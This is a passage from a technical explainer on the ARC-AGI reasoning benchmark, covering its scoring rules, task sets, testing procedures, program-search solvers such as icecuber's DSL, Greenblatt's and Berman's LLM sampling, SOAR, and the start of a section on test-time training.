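# Ensembles and program search on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and the problem of comparing them with single language models

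## The ARC-AGI tests and how they are scored

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the tests, runs a yearly contest on the competition site Kaggle, and publishes scores for commercial models.

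Contest entries and commercial models sometimes get nearly the same score, but the scores are hard to compare. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists results from May 2025 on one set of 100 unpublished puzzles. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, scored 56.0%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0%. The ARChitects had trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on puzzles of this kind and written software that trained it again on every new puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), contest entries had to finish in under twelve hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection and about $10 worth of computing. OpenAI sells o3 for general use and runs it in its own data centres. The three-point gap does not rank two models, because it compares a whole purpose-built solver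 with one general model under different budgets and rules.

### One task, from examples to answer

A single ARC puzzle is a "task". One of the tasks that Chollet used to illustrate the format has a red object that moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a one-row version, far smaller than most real tasks, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
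|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | `R . . . B .` | `. . . R B .` |
| Demonstration 2 | `. B . . R .` | `. B R . . .` |
| Test | `R R . . . B` | ? |

The solver sees both halves of each demonstration but only the input of the test. In both demonstrations the red object slides towards the blue one and stops on contact, so the test output should be `. . . R R B`. But a second rule fits the demonstrations just as well. It erases the red object and paints one red cell beside the blue one, on the side the red came from, which gives `. . . . R B`. Most people would choose the first rule because they see the two red cells as a single object that keeps its shape when it moves.

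Chollet calls this kind of background assumption Core Knowledge. It includes the idea that objects hold together and persist, along with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, and young children already have it. ARC tasks are supposed to require no other knowledge, such as language or facts about the world. Real tasks typically have two to five demonstrations, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver also has to decide the size of the output grid.

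The two basic approaches are induction and transduction. Induction means inferring an explicit rule, usually a computer program, and then running it on the test input. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, without writing down a rule. An advantage of induction is that the solver can check the program against the demonstrations before submitting an answer. However, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) points out that a program can reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong on the test input, as the second rule above is.

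### The scoring rule

An answer counts only if every cell is right. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver may submit two answers per test input, and the input counts as solved if either is correct. So a solver with both of the rules above among its candidates can submit both outputs and get full credit. This helps an ensemble, a system that pools candidate answers from several models, runs or methods, because the right grid only has to be among its final two.

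Most tasks have one test input, but some have two or more. If task *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* test inputs and the solver gets *c<sub>i</sub>* of them right, then over *N* tasks

score = 100 × (1/*N*) × Σ (*c<sub>i</sub>* / *n<sub>i</sub>*)

The score is the average, over all tasks, of the fraction of test inputs solved. On a set of 120 tasks, solving one full task adds 0.83 percentage points, and solving one of a task's two test inputs adds half of that.

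Nguyen and Trinh state the rule this way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules page for 2026, instead describes an average across all test outputs, which would give more weight to tasks with several test inputs. The published scores fit the per-task version. The winning score of 2025 was 24.03%, which is 28 and 5/6 tasks out of 120, and the other four prize-winning scores that year are also multiples of one-sixth of a task. An average across all test outputs would be very unlikely to produce that pattern five times.

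The original rule, in Chollet's 2019 paper, allowed three tries per test input and gave credit for a task only if the solver got all of its test inputs right.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

The dispute over search and tuning goes back to Chollet's definition of intelligence. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by supplying huge amounts of training data (experience). His standard example is chess. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is evidence that they can learn other things too. A chess program may play well without that general ability to learn.

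Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this measure, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that started with less built-in knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent, after adjusting for how much the new tasks differ from anything it had met before. ARC is designed to control for these factors. Its tasks assume only Core Knowledge and include only a few demonstrations each, and neither the system nor its developer should have seen the test tasks beforehand.

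The definition can be read narrowly or widely, depending on what counts as experience. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, takes the narrow reading, in which the demonstrations are the experience and the rule is the skill. On that reading, a team may prepare for as long as it likes, provided that its system picks up each new rule from a few examples. A wider reading also counts the preparation, so a set of hand-chosen grid operations is a prior and a large collection of generated practice puzzles is experience. Either could raise a score without making the system better at learning. The same is true of whatever a commercial model learned during its training. The scoring formula counts only solved tasks and doesn't adjust for any of this. Keeping the tasks hidden prevents developers from coding the answers in advance, but not from preparing for this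 kind of puzzle.

The wider reading seems closer to the 2019 paper, which treats the developer's knowledge as part of what a test has to control for. Search is still a legitimate approach. Chollet himself called ARC a program synthesis benchmark and suggested how a solver might work. Its developer would write a small programming language for grid transformations, and the solver would generate candidate programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, choose among them by simplicity or likelihood, and submit the outputs of the best three. He thought that finding a good enough language was critical to progress in general AI. He also warned that the tests might have shortcuts that require no intelligence, and planned public contests to find them.

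### Three versions, and how people do on them

ARC-AGI-1 had such a shortcut in brute-force search through programs. This was the dominant technique in the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, whose entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues saw this as a fault in the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder to find by trying combinations. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the number of holes in a rectangle determines which colour other shapes should take. The ARChitects' system fell from 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise, so the two systems were again level.

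ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, drops the demonstrations. It consists of small game-like environments in which the system takes actions, sees what happens, and must work out both the rules and the goal. Its scores are not comparable with those of the two grid tests.

Two people who tried the original hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 paid participants from many occupations. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within their first two attempts, and further testers then checked the hidden and public evaluation tasks. The often-repeated figure that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes a panel, and is that high largely because of the selection rule. Individually, participants solved 66% of the test pairs they attempted. A system that scores 70% is above that average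 but still well below the panel's score.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks also take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the benchmark, puts the average at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, although the earlier paper on ARC-AGI-2 measured only 2.7 minutes.

### Which tasks a score refers to

Both grid tests divide their tasks into four sets.

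| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1,000 | Learning the format and training models |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Development and self-reported scores |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models; live Kaggle scores for ARC-AGI-2 |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Final Kaggle scores |

Published sources give different sizes for the ARC-AGI-2 training set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 400 tasks, imported from ARC-AGI-1. Nguyen and Trinh, who trained models on the data, give 1,000, and *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for newcomers, gives about 1,000. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives no count, but it says that tasks most test-takers found easy went into the training set, which doesn't fit a simple import of 400 older tasks. The larger number is almost certainly right.

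Answers to the training and public evaluation tasks are on the internet. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the Foundation sends them to outside companies when it tests their models, so some leakage is possible. It never sends out the private tasks. A system can score differently on each set. The ARChitects scored 56.0% on the semi-private set and won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set.

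In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, Kaggle's "public leaderboard" shows scores on the *semi-private* tasks. It is called public because everyone can see the ranking while the contest is running. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22 on this leaderboard. That score is on hidden tasks, so it isn't comparable with a self-reported score on the public evaluation set. The winning 91.25% that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December is a private-set score.

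### Offline on Kaggle, or through an API

Teams in the Kaggle contest submit a complete program, which Kaggle runs. For ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, the program could use four NVIDIA L4 GPUs, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, and had twelve hours to work through 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private. That is an average of three minutes per task. The program has no internet access, so it cannot call GPT or Claude and must include any model it uses. ARC Prize valued the same hardware at about $50 per run in 2025, or roughly 20 cents per task.

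Nguyen and Trinh calculated that, on the four processors, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters can produce about 21 million tokens (word fragments) in twelve hours, or around 62,000 per test input. That is enough for one long attempt at each input but not a second of the same length, so teams have to allocate the time carefully.

The Foundation tests commercial models through their APIs, the paid interfaces that let outside software send requests to a company's model. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a model taking ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 receives the task and returns a grid. By default it has no web search, no means of running code, and no harness, the software around a model that prompts it, stores its state, runs its code and decides what to submit. The Foundation uses a single run on the semi-private set and requires the company to agree not to keep the data.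 Kaggle's L4 and twelve-hour limits don't apply to these models. Instead, the Foundation caps spending at $10,000 a run, or about $83 for each of the 120 tasks, some 400 times the Kaggle figure.

The Kaggle team has very little computing power, far less than the commercial model can use, but it can tune everything around its model. The Foundation adds nothing around the commercial model.

One open model, Qwen3.8-27B, has been tested under both procedures. The Foundation measured it at 42.36% on the semi-private set with no twelve-hour limit. Nguyen and Trinh raised its score on the same set from 26.81% to 44.03% within the Kaggle limits. They trained it further on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, capped how long it could think, had it write a program after each answer and check that program on the demonstrations, and made a long first attempt at every input before starting a second attempt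 at any. They found that most of the gain came from the procedure around the model rather than the extra training. Their tuned system, working under a time limit, scored less than two points higher than the model alone with plenty of time.

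## Searching for a program that fits the examples

Program search is the oldest approach that worked on ARC. The solver generates many candidate programs for a task, keeps those that reproduce every demonstration, and submits their outputs for the test input. These systems differ mainly in how they generate candidates. The leading solvers of 2020 enumerated programs in a hand-written language, while most newer systems have a language model write them.

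### Enumeration in a hand-written language

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes on Kaggle as "icecuber", won the 2020 contest by solving 20.6% of the hidden tasks. His solver used no machine learning. As Chollet had suggested, he wrote a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for transforming grids. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024), it has 42 functions, such as cropping a grid, recolouring it or filling the inside of objects. Some functions come in several versions (the one that erases a colour has a version for each of the ten colours), which makes 142 operations in total. Every operation takes one grid and returns one grid, so any operation can follow any other.

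The solver works through a task like this:

1. It converts the colours to a standard order and guesses the size of the output grid.
2. It bundles all the task's input grids, including the test input, into one "piece".
3. It applies each of the 142 operations to the whole piece, then applies them all again to the results, until the programs are up to four operations long.
4. When two sequences of operations lead to the same grids, it keeps one copy.
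5. It compares every piece with the demonstration outputs. If they all match, it has found a candidate program, and the answer for the test input is already in the piece.
6. If nothing matches exactly, a "greedy stacker" lays several pieces on top of each other, each time choosing the piece that best accounts for the cells still unexplained.
7. It ranks the candidates by simplicity and submits the best three, as the 2020 rules allowed.

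With 142 choices at each step, the number of programs of length *d* is 142<sup>*d*</sup>:

| Length | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 142 |
| 2 | 20,164 |
| 3 | 2,863,288 |
| 4 | 406,586,896 |
| 5 | 57,735,339,232 |

There are about 409 million programs of length four or less. Many are duplicates. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, and a horizontal flip followed by a vertical flip is the same as one 180-degree rotation. The solver stores at most about 10 million pieces, or one for every 40 programs.

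Restricting each operation to a single grid also keeps the search small. If an operation could combine two grids, it could apply to any pair of those 10 million pieces, and there are about 50 trillion pairs. The greedy stacker gets some of the benefit of combining grids without searching all these pairs, because it starts only after the enumeration is over.

People disagree about how much this method would improve with more computing power. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) argued that, without compute limits, brute-force search over a DSL could solve ARC-AGI-1, and that this wouldn't be very expensive for someone with a data centre. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which tested the top two programs from 2020 on tasks built around single concepts, doubted that such a search would come close to human performance even with many more operations. The growth rate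 supports the second view. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible programs by 142, so a computer 20,000 times as powerful (about 142²) allows programs only two steps longer. A richer language would make the programs shorter, but a person would have to write that language.

Wind put a lot of effort into the language. Xu, Khalil and Sanner point out in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) that he first solved 200 ARC tasks by hand. *Formal Fields* (2020), which presents another program-search system tried on the contest, says he also spent time guessing which ideas the unseen tasks might use. In Chollet's terms, these ideas are priors that come from the developer. Wind wrote, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." When ARC Prize ran his solver again in 2024, it scored 39% on the public evaluation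 set but only 17% on the semi-private set.

Xu and colleagues made the search smaller by having programs operate on objects. Their solver, ARGA, first turns each grid into a graph whose nodes are objects. Its programs select objects (for example, all grey ones with six cells) and then move, recolour or extend them. ARGA also works out constraints from the demonstrations. For example, if no object changes position in any of them, it drops every operation that would move one.

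On 160 tasks about objects, ARGA solved 57 and Wind's solver solved 64, with one answer allowed per task. For the tasks it solved, ARGA searched about 7,500 states on average, against 2.25 million for Wind's solver. ARGA used only 4 basic filters and 11 transformations. However, Xu and colleagues developed these while looking at some of the same 160 tasks, so the comparison slightly favors ARGA.

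Choosing the right objects is part of the problem. Moving a shape takes one operation if the solver treats it as one object, but several if the solver treats it as separate cells. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that searches simultaneously for a way to divide the grid into objects and for a program. Each candidate has three parts: one extracts objects, one transforms them, and one draws the result as a grid.

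### Judging programs by compression

An enumerating solver like Wind's needs a way to choose among programs of different lengths, and a search that improves programs gradually also needs to know which of two failures is closer. Compression offers an answer to both. Under the minimum description length principle, the best program is the one that minimises

L(program) + L(data | program)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the program down, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors.

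For example, if each step is one of 142 operations, specifying it takes log<sub>2</sub> 142, or about 7.2 bits, so a four-step program takes about 29 bits. A program that simply stores a 10-by-10 output grid needs about 332 bits, because it must specify 100 cells in ten possible colours. Correcting one wrong cell takes about 10 bits, to give its position and colour. A four-step program that gets two cells wrong therefore needs about 49 bits, far fewer than the stored grid needs, so the search can keep it and try to improve it.

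*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) presents a system that uses this principle to search for descriptions of grids. The system solved 29 of the 400 training tasks at 30 seconds per task, up from 5 in an earlier version.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a much stronger solver of this family, built without any neural network to see how far purely symbolic reasoning could go. AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a task's grids, weighing their errors against their complexity. It uses an evolutionary search rather than enumerating every program, varying existing programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge guide the search. It also returns a weighted set of possible answers, which is useful for a benchmark that accepts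 two attempts and for pooling its answers with a neural network's.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, a score of 13.33%. Each task took 30 CPU-seconds and cost $0.000035, and on Kaggle's hardware AlexNot can run all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. Case and Danger say its score is on par with the top three private-set scores of 2025 and that it is over 5,000 times cheaper. The cost claim holds up, since a Kaggle run cost roughly 20 cents per task. The scores are harder to compare because AlexNot's comes from published tasks and the contest scores come from hidden ones.

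It is still a surprising result on a benchmark designed to resist brute-force search.

### Sampling programs from a language model

A language model can write programs in Python, so nobody has to decide in advance which grid operations a solver may use. It also starts from plausible programs, because it was trained on a great deal of code. Favole and colleagues describe a system by Dyachenko that combines the two approaches. A language model writes a few programs in a small DSL, and a genetic algorithm then tests 8,000 variants per generation. On 60 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the language model solved 2 by itself and the genetic search solved 4 more.

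Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, showed in 2024 how much a language model could gain from sampling many programs. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per task, using prompts that included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. He ran the programs on the demonstrations and chose among them by how well they did. He also showed GPT-4o some of its failed programs and asked it to revise them. The method scored 50% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

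In ARC Prize's check, the method scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt scored 9% and 5%. ARC Prize later wrote in its review of OpenAI's o1 model that the 43% score took 2,048 programs per task. If the 42% and 50% runs differed only in the number of programs, each doubling of that number added about four percentage points.

Suppose that one sampled program is right with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent samples include at least one right program is

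1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.002, a single program is almost certainly wrong, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 programs is right is 1 − 0.998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 86%. The following table gives the same calculation for easier and harder tasks.

| Chance per program | 1 program | 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
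| 0.002 | 0.2% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0002 | 0.02% | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 0.00002 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2% | 15% |

Each row is ten times harder than the one above and needs ten times as many samples, so every tenfold increase in sampling brings roughly one more level of difficulty within reach. This explains why scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of samples when a benchmark has a similar number of tasks at each level. ARC Prize noted the same pattern and added that it should hold as long as the search has an outside way to check answers.

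The formula is easy to misuse because *p* can differ between tasks, and using its average can give the wrong success rate. Suppose *p* is 0.004 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.002, but 1,000 samples succeed on 49% of tasks instead of 86%, and more samples can't raise that above 50%.

A model can also keep giving the same few answers. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) found that the share of new output grids fell very quickly as he sampled more programs from a 7-billion-parameter coding model. When he showed the model its earlier programs and asked for something different, it often copied them.

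### Programs that fit the examples and are still wrong

Sampling determines *coverage*, which is how often a right answer is among the candidates. The solver must then pick out that answer, which is the problem of *selection*. Checking programs on the demonstrations removes most wrong candidates, but not all. For example, the previous section's rule that paints one red cell beside the blue object fits both demonstrations but fails when the red object is two cells wide. Neither demonstration contains a wide red object, so they cannot distinguish this rule from the correct one.

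Some programs fit the demonstrations without containing any rule. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (a write-up of three months' work on the 2025 contest), found that around 5–20% of the programs its models produced had output values written directly into the code. In the worst cases, the program looks up each demonstration input and returns the stored output, so it scores perfectly on the demonstrations but usually can't produce a sensible output for a new grid. Simple text filters miss many of these programs because the stored values can be spread over several blocks of code, so Trelis trained a small classifier to find them. The team gave these programs less weight instead of deleting them, since they are occasionally right.

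How much this matters depends on how rare the right programs are. If a fraction *p* of sampled programs is right, and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones fits the demonstrations anyway, the share of surviving programs that are right, called the precision of the check, is

precision = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Among 1,000 programs with *p* = 0.002 and *f* = 0.003, on average 2 are right and 3 are wrong but still pass the examples, so the precision is 40%. With those five survivors, a solver that submits the outputs of two chosen at random has a 70% chance of including a right one.

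If a task is ten times harder and the solver samples ten times as many programs, there are still 2 right programs, but now 30 wrong ones pass as well. Precision falls to about 6%, and the chance that two random picks include a right program falls to 12%. The extra sampling restores coverage but makes selecting a right program much harder. One remedy is to count how many programs produce each output grid, because wrong programs often disagree with each other.

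In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Wind's solver sometimes found programs that fitted every demonstration but failed the test. On tasks that require adding to objects, it fitted all the demonstrations in 35 cases but solved only 21, so at most 60% of those fits led to a right answer. On tasks about moving objects, it fitted 21 and solved 15, or at most 71%. These are upper limits because a program that fails a demonstration can still get the test right. For example, Wind's solver got 28 recolouring tasks right but fitted all the demonstrations in only 23.

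ARGA did better, solving 57 of the 63 tasks whose demonstrations it fitted. Its small language probably helped, because a search through millions of combinations is more likely to find one that fits by accident.

False positives are sometimes only a minor problem. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a system that writes five candidate programs per task with the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Choosing among them by their fit to the demonstrations achieved about 95% of the score possible with perfect selection. The system scored 57.50% on the public evaluation set, so perfect selection would have added only around three points. But the system had only five candidates, and a fairly capable model wrote each one after examining the patterns in detail, so the result doesn't carry over to thousands of samples from a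 weaker model.

Selection was already nearly perfect, so Moghe and Chin tried to generate better candidates. In their first system, five agents study the demonstrations and describe possible patterns in words, and a separate agent turns these descriptions into Python. They then let the programming agent request new descriptions when its current idea was failing, which raised the score to 67.25%, at $0.62 per task. The same model scored 15.50% when it had to write an answer in one go. The test tasks are public, so the absolute scores may be too high, but the model was the same throughout and the 52-point gain comes from the procedure. Removing the feedback from failed demonstrations in the first system lowered the score by only 0.75 points, so rethinking the pattern seems to have helped much more than repairing the code.

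### Revising programs and reusing them

Writing every program from scratch wastes information, because a program that solves two of three demonstrations may need only a small change. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a system that Jeremy Berman built around this idea in late 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes 250 Python functions for a task. If any fit all the demonstrations, the system picks the best two and stops. Otherwise it ranks the functions by the number of demonstrations they solve completely, then by the number of cells they get right in the others. It then asks Claude for ten revisions of each of the best ten, and repeats this process with smaller numbers, up to 500 functions in total.

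Ranking can exclude the only function that solves a particular demonstration. If 30 functions solve only the first two demonstrations and one function solves only the third, the top ten will all fail the third. Berman therefore ran a second track alongside the first, with prompts that combine several functions and include, for each solved demonstration, at least one function that solves it.

The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 14%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

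It is less clear how much of this came from revision. Berman compared two versions on 60 training tasks, with 200 model calls each. One wrote 200 functions from scratch and solved 42 tasks. The other wrote four generations of 50 and solved 45. He took this as support for revision, noting that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations. But a difference of three tasks out of 60 could easily be chance. Writing more functions from scratch would probably have found most of the 19 later solutions too, since the first generation had solved 26 tasks and the version without revision reached 42.

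In 2025 Berman switched from evolving Python programs to evolving English instructions, with up to 40 candidates per task. The new system, which he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, used xAI's Grok 4 and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English makes it easier to describe an irregular shape or a vague visual idea, but a language model can make mistakes when it carries out the instructions, whereas a Python interpreter runs a correct program reliably. If the model applies a correct rule without error 90% of the time, that rule passes three demonstrations only 73% of the time, so the search may discard a good rule. Trelis reported that this approach didn't work with models weaker than Grok 4.

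Berman changed both the model and the language, so we can't tell from his two scores which change mattered. Eric Pang's system is a better comparison because it also used Grok 4 but still used Python. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman's English version scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher, and the second gap is only about four tasks on a 120-task set. Most of the improvement since 2024 therefore probably came from the stronger model.

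Earlier systems treated each task in isolation and discarded everything they had written for it. Pang added a growing library of promising programs, and the prompt for a new task includes the library program that currently does best on it. He borrowed from DreamCoder, a program-search system that alternates between solving tasks and adding useful pieces of its solutions to its language. A summary of his code on Context7, a documentation site, describes two rounds of five programs per task and a library built from the ARC-AGI-2 training set. If that is right, ten programs per task did nearly as well as Berman's 40 instructions. However, the library counts as preparation, since on the wider reading of Chollet's definition it is experience the system had before it saw the test tasks.

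By early 2026, Chollet and colleagues were calling this kind of loop, which keeps improving a program for a single task, the defining theme of 2025.

| System | Base model | Candidates per task | Score | Test set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o | 2,048 | 43% | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | about $400 |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 500 | 53.6% | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | $29 |
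| SOAR, 2025 | open models, 7 to 123 billion parameters | about 6,000 | 52% | ARC-AGI-1 public | no figure |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | up to 40, in English | 79.6% / 29.4% | ARC-AGI-1 / ARC-AGI-2 | $8.42 on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Pang, 2025 | Grok 4 | about 10 | 77.1% / 26.0% | ARC-AGI-1 / ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | $2.56 on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Moghe and Chin's second system, 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 67.25% | ARC-AGI-1 public | $0.62 |

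The 2024 results are out of date, but they are still useful because the base models were so weak on ARC that most of the score must have come from the search.

The costs are from Moghe and Chin, and the two oldest are rough estimates. The leaderboard that Greenblatt and Berman entered allowed $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 per task. At the estimated $400 per task, Greenblatt's run would have cost $200,000, so the estimate is probably far too high for the run that ARC Prize verified. It is also unclear which test sets some of the scores come from. Favole and colleagues place Pang's scores on the semi-private sets, while Trelis says Pang's and Berman's ARC-AGI-2 scores are on public evaluation tasks.

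### Training the model on its own attempts

These systems all leave the language model unchanged as it writes programs, whereas SOAR also trains it. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) introduced SOAR and won second place in ARC Prize's paper awards that year. SOAR alternates between search and training. A language model samples and revises programs for many tasks, and SOAR then fine-tunes the model on the results so that it starts the next search with better guesses.

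Hard tasks produce very few correct programs to train on, so SOAR also uses incorrect ones, through a method called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the task is to slide a two-cell red object towards a blue one, and the model writes a program that paints just one red cell beside the blue object. The program is wrong for this task, but it correctly solves a different task with the same input grids and the outputs that the program actually produced. SOAR adds that new task and the program to the training data.

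SOAR first does this on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It then continues on the test tasks, where it can check programs against the demonstrations without knowing the test answers. Finally, it runs the programs on the test inputs and takes a vote, giving more weight to programs that fit the demonstrations better. It solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks, and Trelis puts the best combination of SOAR models above 55%. Without the search, GPT-4.1 solved 8.00% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.75%.

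Those comparisons mix the effect of training with the effect of sampling. Trelis tried to separate them using SOAR's published curves for one of its models, Mistral Large. With 32 samples per task, the model scored 26% before training on the test tasks and about 41% after one round. That gain of about 15 points also reflects extra sampling, because the training data came from 3,000 sampled programs and 3,000 revisions per task, which the count of 32 leaves out. The gain is much smaller when measured against the untrained model at the highest level of sampling.

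The repeated-sampling formula explains why. Training might raise *p* from 0.002 to 0.02, which would cut the next search from 2,000 programs to 200. But a team that has already sampled thousands of programs to get its training data usually has the right program among them, and could have submitted that program's output without training.

### Failures on ARC-AGI-2

Trelis had planned to apply SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. After three months of work, its best score on the semi-private set was 1.67%, or two of 120 tasks. That score came from a compressed 14-billion-parameter model from SOAR, which wrote 64 programs per task and made 32 revisions.

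One problem was a lack of correct programs to train on. The team spent thousands of dollars on stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini Pro, to collect them, but found fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks and 50 of the 137 hardest training tasks.

The other was the number of samples. With models of this size, Kaggle's limit of four processors and twelve hours allows around a hundred programs per task, whereas Greenblatt had thousands. With 64 samples and *p* = 0.002, the chance of getting at least one correct program is 12%. For most ARC-AGI-2 tasks, *p* was probably far lower. Under these conditions, revising programs never beat writing more of them. The team concluded that revision is worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of samples, when new attempts have almost stopped helping.

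Barbadillo had a similar experience. He trained a model to draw pictures with up to five elements, then used hindsight relabelling on its failed attempts at a harder picture. The model learned to reproduce drawings with over 100 elements. For ARC itself, he used an existing program-writing model and scored about 22% on ARC-AGI-1 with around 500 programs per task. His search-and-learn system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

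The two accounts disagree about relabelling. Barbadillo found that searching and learning together beat search alone for the same number of programs. Trelis found no clear benefit from training on relabelled failures, though its comparisons were noisy, and the failed programs it looked at rarely resembled anything in a real ARC task. Both could be right, because learning from a failed drawing helps with the next one, while a failed ARC program may perform a meaningless transformation that no task requires.

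In 2026, Frieder's system scored 87.22 on the same semi-private set, within the same hardware and time limits but with a much newer open model. Its agents write programs and test them in separate workspaces, so the two failures above do not show that writing programs is the wrong approach to ARC-AGI-2.

In 2025, though, both Trelis and Barbadillo got their best scores from small models that predict the output grid directly, after further training on the demonstrations of the new tasks. Trelis reached 6.67% on the semi-private set after switching to this method. Barbadillo scored 11.94% with it in April, before he turned to program search, and could not improve on that in the remaining six months. Trelis notes that a model that predicts grids can start training on the demonstrations at once, because they already consist of input and output grids. A model that writes programs has to find some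 useful programs first, and on ARC-AGI-2 that step kept failing.

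## Retraining a small model on each puzzle

Program search checks candidate programs against the demonstrations. A model that predicts the output grid directly can instead use the demonstrations as training data. In test-time training, the solver updates the model's weights on one task's demonstrations, predicts that task's test output, and then discards the update. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) credit Jack Cole of the MindsAI team with first suggesting this for ARC. The three won the 2024 contest with the method as the ARChitects, and NVARC, which won in 2025, built on their system.

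### From three demonstrations to an answer

The preparation starts with a small language model and many practice tasks. The official training sets are small, so teams generate more tasks. RE-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel, can produce any number of new examples for the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but it adds no new rules. BARC, a system by Li and colleagues, gets new rules by having a language model write new generator programs. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) generated more than 2.3 million tasks from symmetries, paths through the grid and cellular automata.

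Training on these tasks teaches the model the format and many common transformations, but not the rule of a hidden task. Suppose that a new task has three demonstrations, A, B and C. The solver turns them into practice examples with known answers:

1. It hides the output of C, keeps A and B as demonstrations, and has the model predict the hidden output. It then does the same for A and for B. This "leave-one-out" construction gives 3 examples.
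2. It puts the two remaining demonstrations in both possible orders, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 examples.
3. It rotates and reflects all the grids of an example together. There are eight ways to do this, including leaving them as they are, so there are now 6 × 8 = 48 examples.
4. It recolours them. With the original colours and five random recolourings, the total is 48 × 6 = 288.

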